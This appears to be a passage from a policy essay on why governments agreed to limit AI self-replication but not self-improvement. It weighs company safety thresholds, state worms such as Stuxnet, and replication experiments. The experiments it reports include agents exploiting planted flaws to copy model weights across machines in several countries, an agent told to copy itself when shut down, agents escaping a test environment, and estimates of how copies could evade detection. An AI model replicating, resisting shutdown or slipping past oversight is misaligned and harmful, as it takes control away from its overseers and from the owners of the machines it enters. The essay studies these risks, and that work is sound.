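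Anthropic has since loosened its policy as a whole. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors had strong safety measures. The argument about competition is reasonable, but it applies to every threshold, including any for replication that a government might ask companies to adopt voluntarily.

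OpenAI's model Astra gives some idea of what happens when a company reaches a threshold that it has kept. Under the 2025 framework, a "critical" level of hacking ability meant halting further development until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Fortune (2026) reported that the early evidence led to tighter internal security, and that OpenAI paused some training after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment. The threshold placed some burden on OpenAI but didn't keep Astra off the market, as the company began to release it with a critical rating about a month after the announcement.

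All this counts somewhat against the danger explanation. The companies knew their models better than any minister in Seoul did, and they concluded that the level of replication ability they expected soon did not justify much extra precaution. They also had money at stake, so we should give their judgement less weight, but still some.

### Four products and the word "approval"

A company threshold concerns how capable a model is. The Beijing statement also involves human permission, and whether it restricts any current product depends mostly on what counts as permission. Read strictly, the IDAIS phrase "explicit human approval and assistance" means that a person has to agree to each copy and help make it, while on a looser reading someone only has to approve the arrangement in advance.

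| Product | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that starts further agents | Forbidden if it can start them without asking | Allowed |
| Cloud service that adds copies under load | Allowed, unless an AI system makes the decision | Allowed |
| Open-weight model able to copy itself | Forbidden | Allowed, since any user can approve |
| Agent sold to earn money and copy itself | Forbidden | Allowed |

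Coding tools and research assistants already start further agents. The main agent divides up a job, opens several new sessions of the same model, gives each a part and collects the results. If the "system" is the whole agent, with its instructions and tools, then the agent has created other systems "of similar or greater abilities", which the statement expressly covers. One could argue that nothing has replicated, since the new sessions can use copies of the weights that the company is already running. The user asked for a finished program and probably never thought about how many agents would work on it. A strict reading would therefore require the tool to stop and ask each time, which would defeat much of the product's purpose.

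The cloud service is an easier case. When more customers arrive, scheduling software loads the weights onto another server, and when they leave it shuts the extra copy down. This makes far more copies than any experiment on self-replication, but the model has no part in it. Engineers wrote the rule for adding copies and usually set a maximum. The case gets harder if a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. An agent that decides to run more copies of its own model is copying itself in a fairly plain sense, even if it is responding to the same customer demand and stays within the same budget. The company could reply that it approved the budget for those copies.

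The wording is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Releasing one doesn't cross the line, but the statement also covers the ability to self-replicate, and a downloaded model can run on the machine that stores its weights, with whatever tools the new owner gives it. The developer can't make it ask for approval once the new owner has removed its safeguards. If any owner's approval is enough, the ban hardly limits open-weight models, but if only the developer's approval counts, nobody may release a model capable of copying itself.

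The second version would require some of the people who signed to give up a lot. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing, and the company has since published the weights of leading models, as Alibaba and DeepSeek have. American companies that keep their best weights private would give up much less. A strict ban would therefore divide the industry partly along national lines, which the scientists presumably didn't intend.

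No major AI company advertises self-replication as a feature. The nearest products are experimental agents, mentioned in the Singapore Consensus, that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Suppose a buyer starts one and ticks a box that lets it use its earnings to set up copies. The Beijing wording, read strictly, forbids this because the buyer has explicitly approved the copying but hasn't assisted with it. The ministers in Seoul wrote "approval or permission", which would allow it, even though this is almost exactly what people imagine when they worry about self-replicating AI. It also isn't clear whether the buyer's consent extends to copies that the copies make, perhaps long after the buyer has lost interest.

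So the claim that the ban constrains nothing in use is true only on the loose reading. On the strict reading, the ban restricts some systems already in use, and it will restrict more as companies give agents more freedom. The signatories never had to choose between the two readings, which must have made the text easier to sign.

### Armed forces have used self-spreading software

The other claim, that no state wants the capability, is true only of AI. For years, states have wanted software that copies itself, and they have used it.

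Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Its makers evidently worried about losing control of it, because they designed it to do damage only where it found equipment like the plant's and to stop spreading after a set date in 2012. It still infected around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran.

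The people behind NotPetya were less careful. In June 2017 they released it through Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

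Neither program was an AI system, and both followed instructions that people had written beforehand. A self-copying AI might appeal to a military or intelligence service because it could adapt to a network its makers had never seen and keep working after it lost contact with them or some of its copies were discovered. These are real advantages against an isolated target such as Natanz.

Armed forces also have good reasons not to want self-replicating AI. An enemy can study any copy that reaches its computers, and the weights of a leading model are worth far more than the code of a worm. A program that makes its own decisions would be harder to confine than Stuxnet, and Russia's experience with Rosneft suggests that the attacker's own side may suffer too. Most of the benefits are also available without replication. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had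 used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. China denied involvement. The model ran on Anthropic's own service throughout and did not have to copy itself. Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, but a government can avoid that problem by running a model on its own computers.

States probably have only a modest interest in self-copying AI today. That interest could grow if models became smaller, or if defenders got better at cutting off remote attackers.

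Even a state with a strong interest in using self-copying AI could accept the ban as worded. If an officer orders the release of such a system and technicians help launch it, humans have explicitly approved and assisted, as the ban requires. The wording doesn't clearly require approval from the owner of the infected computer. The same statement has a separate red line on AI systems that autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious harm, which would restrict armed forces much more.

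### Whether silence gives up a claim

No government has publicly claimed a right to self-replicating AI, but that silence doesn't commit any of them to forgoing it. Under international law, states are generally free to do what no rule forbids. Governments also rarely announce what they intend to do in secret, and nobody defended a right to build Stuxnet before using it.

States usually speak up when a proposed rule would bind them, as they did over blinding lasers. Defence ministries have not yet had a binding text on self-replication to object to. Where governments have written binding law on AI, they have tended to protect their own freedom to act from the start. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

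A public promise might not be enough either. In 2015 a United Nations expert group that included Russia and the United States agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Two years later, the NotPetya cyberattack hit Ukrainian banks, government offices and energy companies.

### Obeying the ban and proving it

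Obeying the ban could cost a developer very little, but proving that it had obeyed could still be extremely expensive. On the loose reading, a company that sells chatbots can comply without changing anything it does. But the scientists in Beijing put the burden of proof on developers, and the cost of meeting it depends on exactly what they have to prove.

The statement refers to AI *systems*, not models. A system includes the tools a model can use and the computers it can reach. A company could therefore try to show that its system gives a capable model no access to the model's own weights and no way to rent a server. For companies that keep their weights private, this is mostly a matter of security, much of which they need anyway to prevent theft. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives a rough idea of the relative burden. It recommended the second of RAND's security levels for a model that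 could replicate, the third for one that could substantially speed up AI research, and the fourth for one that could automate the research completely. It warned that the security might have "substantial innovation costs" only for the fourth level.

That estimate may be too low, since the company made it with human misuse in mind. Google DeepMind has since acknowledged that the RAND scale was not specifically designed for models that try to escape on their own. An outside thief starts with no access, whereas an agent that writes code for its developer may already have a lot. To keep the agent away from the weights, the developer would have to restrict some of the agent's most useful work.

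Proving that a model lacks the ability altogether would cost far more. Anthropic has tried to show something similar about automated research by arguing that its models fall short of the relevant threshold. In February 2026, it admitted that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). There is no obvious reason why replication would be easier to rule out. But this is the only kind of proof available for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control the systems other people build around it.

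Armed forces would bear the heaviest burden. A government can easily promise that it won't let AI copy itself without an officer's approval. But to prove it was keeping that promise, it would have to let foreign inspectors examine the software it uses to spy on the inspectors' own countries. Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse this sort of inspection.

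## The comparison with self-improvement

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human direction. Governments have since issued a joint statement repeating the concern about copying, but agreement on limiting self-improvement has been much harder to win.

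This comparison is about as close as the subject comes to a natural experiment, in which events change one thing and leave the rest the same. The limits on self-replication and self-improvement had the same signatories, date and test of human approval, but only self-improvement became valuable to AI companies. If the no-sacrifice explanation is right, the limit on self-improvement should have lost support as it required companies to give up more, however dangerous people thought self-improvement was. If danger drove the agreement, that limit should have kept at least as much support as the one on copying, provided people consider self-improvement at least as dangerous. The comparison is weakened because improvement is also harder to define than copying and comes in degrees.

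### From a ban to a list of precautions

The ministers in Seoul kept only the limit on copying, while the scientists kept both when they met again in Venice.

In April 2025, researchers from Chinese and Western institutions, including Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the American group Redwood Research, tried to turn the limit on self-improvement into guidance developers could follow. Their paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. It describes two thresholds and what developers should have in place before reaching each. The researchers noted that nobody had worked out what meaningful human approval would consist of, and they didn't try to define it.

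A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

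The second threshold is probably higher. Agents reach it when they can give themselves or other systems catastrophic abilities, such as being able to kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks they find. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, and the AI systems themselves, from taking the software.

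None of this would stop a company from automating its research. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The limit on copying was weakened less, since developers are still supposed to prevent a system from exfiltrating its own weights. One reason is that the two dangers compound, because a system that escaped and kept improving itself might do little harm at first and become extremely dangerous months or years later.

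### Automated research became worth money

In March 2024, a ban on self-improvement would mostly have restricted plans. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so a strict ban would have disrupted their daily work.

It is less clear how much this speeds up progress, even within one company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good result from one of its models to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according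 to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Something may have changed in between, or the company may have been more cautious in its report than Kavukcuoglu was in his interview. Either way, AI was doing work that Google DeepMind would otherwise have had to pay engineers to do.

The evaluation organisation METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

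Companies also want to go further and automate the research that improves AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described a plan to build automated researchers for this purpose, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). One former company researcher interviewed for the paper said that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company could gain more by using such a model for its own research than by selling access to it. In 12 of the 25 interviews, researchers mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for companies to keep these models to themselves.

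Nobody has made a comparable business case for AI that copies itself without permission.

### Researchers fear it but disagree about a red line

Field and colleagues asked researchers about red lines for automated AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that automation would make every other risk worse.

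The participants nevertheless disagreed on whether a red line was a good idea. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

The researchers who expressed little concern were largely academics, while company staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss its risks. If money determined people's opinions, we might expect company staff to play down the danger instead. They still aren't impartial, because the belief that AI will soon transform research also helps a company raise money, and people who hold that belief are more likely to take a job there.

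Objections to red lines came from inside and outside the companies. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. For example, a regulator can easily check a model's score on a programming test, but a model could pass without being able to improve itself, or fail and still be dangerous. It is also hard to say where self-improvement begins, since even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, improves the software it processes.

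A company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some participants expected enforcement to require authoritarian control or a level of surveillance they couldn't justify.

The third objection was about timing. A former company researcher argued that a red line could be drawn too early, holding back useful work, or too late to be of any use. A current company researcher suspected that automated research might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have sacrificed progress for nothing.

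Of the three objections, only the one about timing is mainly about what a ban would cost. The other two would apply even if automated research had no commercial value, which suggests that money doesn't explain the whole difference.

The study is too small to settle much. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They found many through papers and workshops on self-improvement, which probably attracted people who take the idea seriously, though the researchers also looked for dissenters. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the interviews by position. They also included an optional question about a treaty under which AI could not "copy or improve" itself autonomously. Because the question combined the two limits, the answers could not show whether the same people would have accepted a ban on copying alone.

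### What it would take to enforce a limit

The most detailed plan for stopping self-improvement shows why the objection about enforcement is serious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting progress before AI can automate AI research. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI, which campaigns for such a halt, so they have an incentive to make it look feasible.

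Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, so the coalition would also have to restrict some research, and use interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was breaking the rules. To prevent secret projects, it would track the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

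Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would mean giving up some benefits of AI, ending the United States' lead, possibly exposing secrets through inspections, and hurting industry and financial markets. They think avoiding a serious chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices, but they also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

Companies that keep their weights private could comply with much of a ban on self-replication through security measures they need anyway, but stopping AI research doesn't overlap in this way with anything they already need to do.

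### Bills in Washington and a warning from China

American legislators have recently paid far more attention to self-improvement than to copying. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities.

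The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The most relevant part of the proposal would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason also mentions hacking, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds help with weapons design, deceiving humans and a system modifying its own functions. Self-replication is not among these five. If it is the sixth, it has attracted very little attention, even though scientists put it first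 on their own lists.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, published a hostile account of the bill, but its main criticism is strong. The sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI that builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. The bill's text mentions the term only once and never defines it.

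Casar has since turned to a narrower ban. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill.

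On 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a third proposal, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

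The one American bill that mentions self-replication is the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. According to Rep. Sherman's office, it would fund grants for research into ways to monitor AI for self-replication, self-awareness and ambition, and to prevent them. Legislators who want to address self-improvement have instead proposed bans and prison sentences.

None of the proposed bans has become law. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", promised to keep the United States ahead of China, and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. By contrast, no government talks about self-replication as a race it must win. Even some people who worry about superintelligence did not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI,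 praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

China's government has warned about self-improvement without banning it. In its September 2026 framework, as MIRI quotes it, the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" of learning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement, and that whether this might outrun human expectations and control "demands attention and vigilance". TC260's first framework had described replication as a future possibility, whereas this one describes self-improvement as already under way. This is a stronger factual claim, but it doesn't require anything more of Chinese companies. The warning also suggests that Chinese officials take the idea more seriously than many Chinese researchers do. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally didn't believe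 in runaway self-improvement, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

### Why the two limits parted

The no-sacrifice explanation fits much of this history. Most of the scientists had little to lose from either limit, and they kept both. Governments have endorsed warnings about self-replication, which required nothing of their companies, but have not adopted a ban on self-improvement, which would restrict some of those companies' most valuable work.

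The dates don't fit this explanation so well, because the ministers dropped self-improvement in May 2024, when AI did far less of the companies' work than it does now. They may have wanted to protect what the industry hoped to do, or they may have left self-improvement out because they couldn't agree on what the term meant.

The Beijing scientists also drew a red line at power-seeking, and the ministers in Seoul didn't include it in their list of ways to evade human oversight. No company sells power-seeking as a feature, but it is notoriously hard to define. The ministers may have left it out for that reason, without much money at stake, and they could have left out the limit on self-improvement for the same reason. The comparison is only a rough check, because companies do want agents that can obtain the resources they need for a job, and a clumsy ban on power-seeking might restrict those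 agents.

Self-improvement comes in degrees, which probably matters even more than its lack of a definition. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that people imagine self-improvement as something somebody will one day "get working", but that it seemed much more gradual to the researcher. An assistant that finishes a line of code becomes one that writes a whole program, then one that runs an experiment, then one that chooses the next experiment. None of these steps is an obvious place to stop, so a limit on self-improvement lacks the kind of focal point that Schelling thought made "no gas" easier to keep than "some gas". Copying also has stages, but the appearance of a working copy on a machine where nobody approved it is a fairly distinct event.

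These difficulties are partly connected to commercial value. Drafters were able to define blinding lasers once they found wording that exempted the lasers armies wanted to keep. Governments might do something similar for self-improvement by forbidding AI systems to start training runs that no human has authorised. Clymer and colleagues already want companies to detect this sort of misuse. Such a rule would be much easier to define than a ban on automated research, and companies would give up little by accepting it. But it would leave nearly all of the automation in place, including most of what worries the people who want a ban.

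The least convincing alternative explanation is that the limit on self-improvement failed because people consider self-improvement less dangerous than replication. Most of the interviewed researchers ranked it among the gravest risks. The leading American companies kept their thresholds for automated research when they dropped or demoted those for replication. The idea can alarm outsiders too. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The best evidence for this explanation is ControlAI's British poll, in which a ban on self-improving AI was somewhat less popular than a ban on AI that could break out of its environment.

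This is a serious problem for the danger explanation. If governments chose limits mainly by how grave the danger was, they should have agreed to limit self-improvement at least as readily as copying. A weaker version of the explanation still works, in which governments readily prohibit a danger that has no benefits but try to manage one that has some. That is sensible, but it means that which dangers governments agree to prohibit depends largely on what they would give up by accepting a limit.

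The ministers most plausibly left self-improvement out in 2024 in large part because it was hard to draw a line. Its commercial value probably explains much of why governments have not gone back to it since. A comparison of only two limits can't cleanly separate these causes. The failure of the limit on self-improvement also doesn't make copying less dangerous, since governments could be right to worry about both and still agree only on the limit that requires them to give up less.

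## What replication experiments show about the danger

Researchers who produce copies in the laboratory have so far not agreed on whether an AI system has crossed the red line, though they should be able to if a working copy on a machine where nobody approved it is a distinct event. The Fudan University researchers announced in December 2024 that two models had already crossed it, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind were reporting very little risk from their own models. Engineers were still having much the same argument about another experiment in October 2026. Hardly anyone disputes what the agents did; the argument is about how much the researchers did for them beforehand and whether the result counts as self-replication. The experiments offer much less evidence about how much harm a copying agent could do.

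### Copying onto a machine the researchers supplied

The Fudan claim comes from *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, in which Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file). They connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. Then they told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it alone. A trial succeeded if the model started a copy that could do everything the original could and would keep running without it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

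Neither agent ever refused, though some attempts failed clumsily. In three trials the Llama agent never worked out what a copy needed, and one agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a software conflict. The researchers also played a bad actor and added code that ordered the agent to copy itself whenever someone tried to shut it down. The original stopped and a copy survived, but the idea of surviving came from the researchers.

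The words "local device" are an important limit on the result. The team first had agents copy themselves between two machines on a local network, then moved to a single isolated computer for safety and ran the repeated trials there. Each agent started in the folder that held its own weights and code, and it didn't have to find, pay for or gain access to a second computer. The percentages are also imprecise because each model had only ten trials. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

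The same group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. This time the agent was given the address and login details of a service, and had to log in, start a separate computing environment and copy itself there. Two models succeeded in 70% of trials, and one of the successful models was small enough to run on a personal computer. Generally more capable models tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

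The Fudan researchers think OpenAI and Google DeepMind got such different results from theirs because the companies' agent software failed to bring out what the models could do, and they complain that the companies published too little about it for anyone to check. But the tasks also differed. By the researchers' own comparison, Google DeepMind's agents had to work with a real cloud service and OpenAI's with a bitcoin wallet, and both installed a smaller open-weight model instead of copying themselves. The Fudan agents made a more faithful copy, but on a machine that was much easier to get.

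### Buying or breaking into a machine

Outside a laboratory, nobody would give an agent a second computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its RepliBench tests to measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself without that help. The tests cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. In simplified versions of real tasks, an agent might have to pass a financial service's identity checks or rent a cloud provider's machines.

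According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines. The Fudan agents had installed copies well, but AISI's versions of those tasks were presumably harder. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

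Scoring tasks separately can make an agent look more capable than it is. For example, an agent that completes each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four in a row only 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. Allowing repeated attempts can also make an agent look more capable. RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 task families. A 7% success rate per try is enough to reach that threshold. Failed tries have no consequences in a test, but a real bank may well investigate after nine failed identity checks.

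Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the stages together in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each agent was given a web application with one fairly easy flaw that the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the flaw, get into the machine running the application and leave a working model there. The researchers' success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. The last column of this table includes them.

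| Model directing the copying | Release | Weights copied | Working copies | Excluding refusals | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
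| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | – | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | – | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which their developers keep private. Their results therefore show how well a very capable model can break in and install software, and Palisade's researchers treat them as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do later. The smaller Qwen model is more direct evidence. It runs on a single data-centre chip that costs a dollar or two an hour to rent, and it outperformed an older Qwen model more than four times its size.

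In the most demanding run, the researchers gave that model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy spread to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the run. The run showed that such a chain is possible but did not measure how often one works. When the team repeated the later steps many times in the laboratory with the larger Qwen model, success fell to 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third.

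The machines were easy targets for the agents. They had no firewalls for the web applications, no intrusion detection and no limits on repeated attempts, and they held login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Each also had chips powerful enough to run the copy, which few servers open to the internet have. The researchers also told the agent where to find its target. They think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. The Decoder reports that Palisade also built a public simulator of what would happen if agents could spread just as effectively outside the laboratory. The experiment's limits are good reasons to doubt that they could.

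### Smaller models on television boxes

An agent could run in far more places if it didn't need data-centre chips. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. They also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android television boxes, where it ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, an agent would take about 43 minutes to write 750 words, and agents often write much more than that on a single job.

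In a further test, Zhipu's model GLM-5.2 directed copying across a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four out of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the conditions Anthropic disclosed. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. They also ran the directing model on a separate server because the devices were too small for it.

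Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices without that outside help. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they should reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. This extrapolation is rough, and small models that matched GLM-5.2 on an easy test would still have to pass the harder one.

### Has anyone crossed the line?

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that Anthropic's experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the post as a useful reminder to watch for thresholds of ability. Kurtzer has a point on the narrow question of the name, as a comparison of four experiments shows.

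| Requirement | Qwen 2.5 at Fudan, 2024 | Qwen 3.6 at Palisade | Claude at Palisade | GLM-5.2 at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent started a working model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was a copy of the agent's own model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It ran on a different machine | Not in the repeated trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent got past a barrier to reach that machine | No | Yes, an easy one | Yes, an easy one | No |
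| The agent copied without an instruction to | No | No | No | No |

The Fudan result from 2024 counts as self-replication under the team's own definition, which requires only a separate, working system with the same functions, but not under any definition that requires a second machine. *SOCK* uses a scale instead of a yes or no, and the result falls in the middle of it. The result also doesn't meet AISI's definition, under which models create copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". None of the four experiments produced self-replication by that standard, and most of AISI's RepliBench measures only the skills that self-replication would require.

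The Beijing statement, which covers what a system is *able* to do, is harder to apply. The Fudan researchers approved the copying, but an agent that can copy itself when ordered to could presumably do so without an order, so their approval doesn't show that the system complied with the statement. It is less clear whether the agent had assistance. Nobody helped after the trial began, but the researchers had already supplied the files, hardware and software. Pan and colleagues could reasonably say that the system had crossed this line, but a critic could just as reasonably disagree.

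All this qualifies the idea that self-replication won agreement because it is simple to state. Anyone with the logs can see whose weights the agent copied, where they ended up and whether the new model answers requests. But people can disagree about what "itself", "assistance" and "autonomous" mean, and the drafters could have prevented most of that disagreement by choosing one row of the table as their definition. A ban on any agent installing its own weights on a machine without the owner's consent, whoever gave the order, would cover the Qwen agents at Palisade if they did the same thing outside the laboratory, regardless of their intentions.

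### What a copy needs before it can do harm

OpenAI stopped tracking replication partly because it hadn't worked out how copying would lead to severe harm. A copy that only answers questions on a server does little or no harm. The studies measured some of the things replicating agents would need to become a grave danger and assumed the rest. The agents would need computing power, money (unless they stole the computing power), a way to stay undetected, the ability to adapt when conditions changed, and a motive.

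Of the resources a self-replicating agent needs, the experiments cover computing power best. RepliBench tests whether agents can buy it, Palisade's researchers tested whether agents could take it, and Zhou and Freeman asked how little of it an agent would need. Only RepliBench tests whether agents can get money, and it uses simplified tasks. No study tested whether an agent could earn enough over several months to keep itself and its copies running.

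The evidence on adaptation is mixed but fairly impressive. The second Fudan study put some agents in harsher conditions, with missing software, restricted networks or too little disk space, and some still succeeded. Palisade's agents handled a different flaw at each step of the chain without any advance description of it. But none of these obstacles changed while the agent worked on them, and no agent in these studies faced the harder test of a security team that notices an intruder and starts to change things.

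Detection is the biggest gap, because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. Each successful replication in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and its researchers cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy that lasted ten days could make 240 attempts. The population would grow if more than about one attempt in 240 succeeded, and die out if fewer did. The laboratory success rates are far higher than that, but an attempt in the real world includes finding a suitable, vulnerable machine. Nobody knows how often that would succeed, because measuring it would mean letting an agent attack other people's computers. A copy may also be detected in less than ten days. Copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes and then running expensive chips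 hard, which their owner has good reason to notice. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models, so the traffic might not look strange.

### Whether an agent would want to

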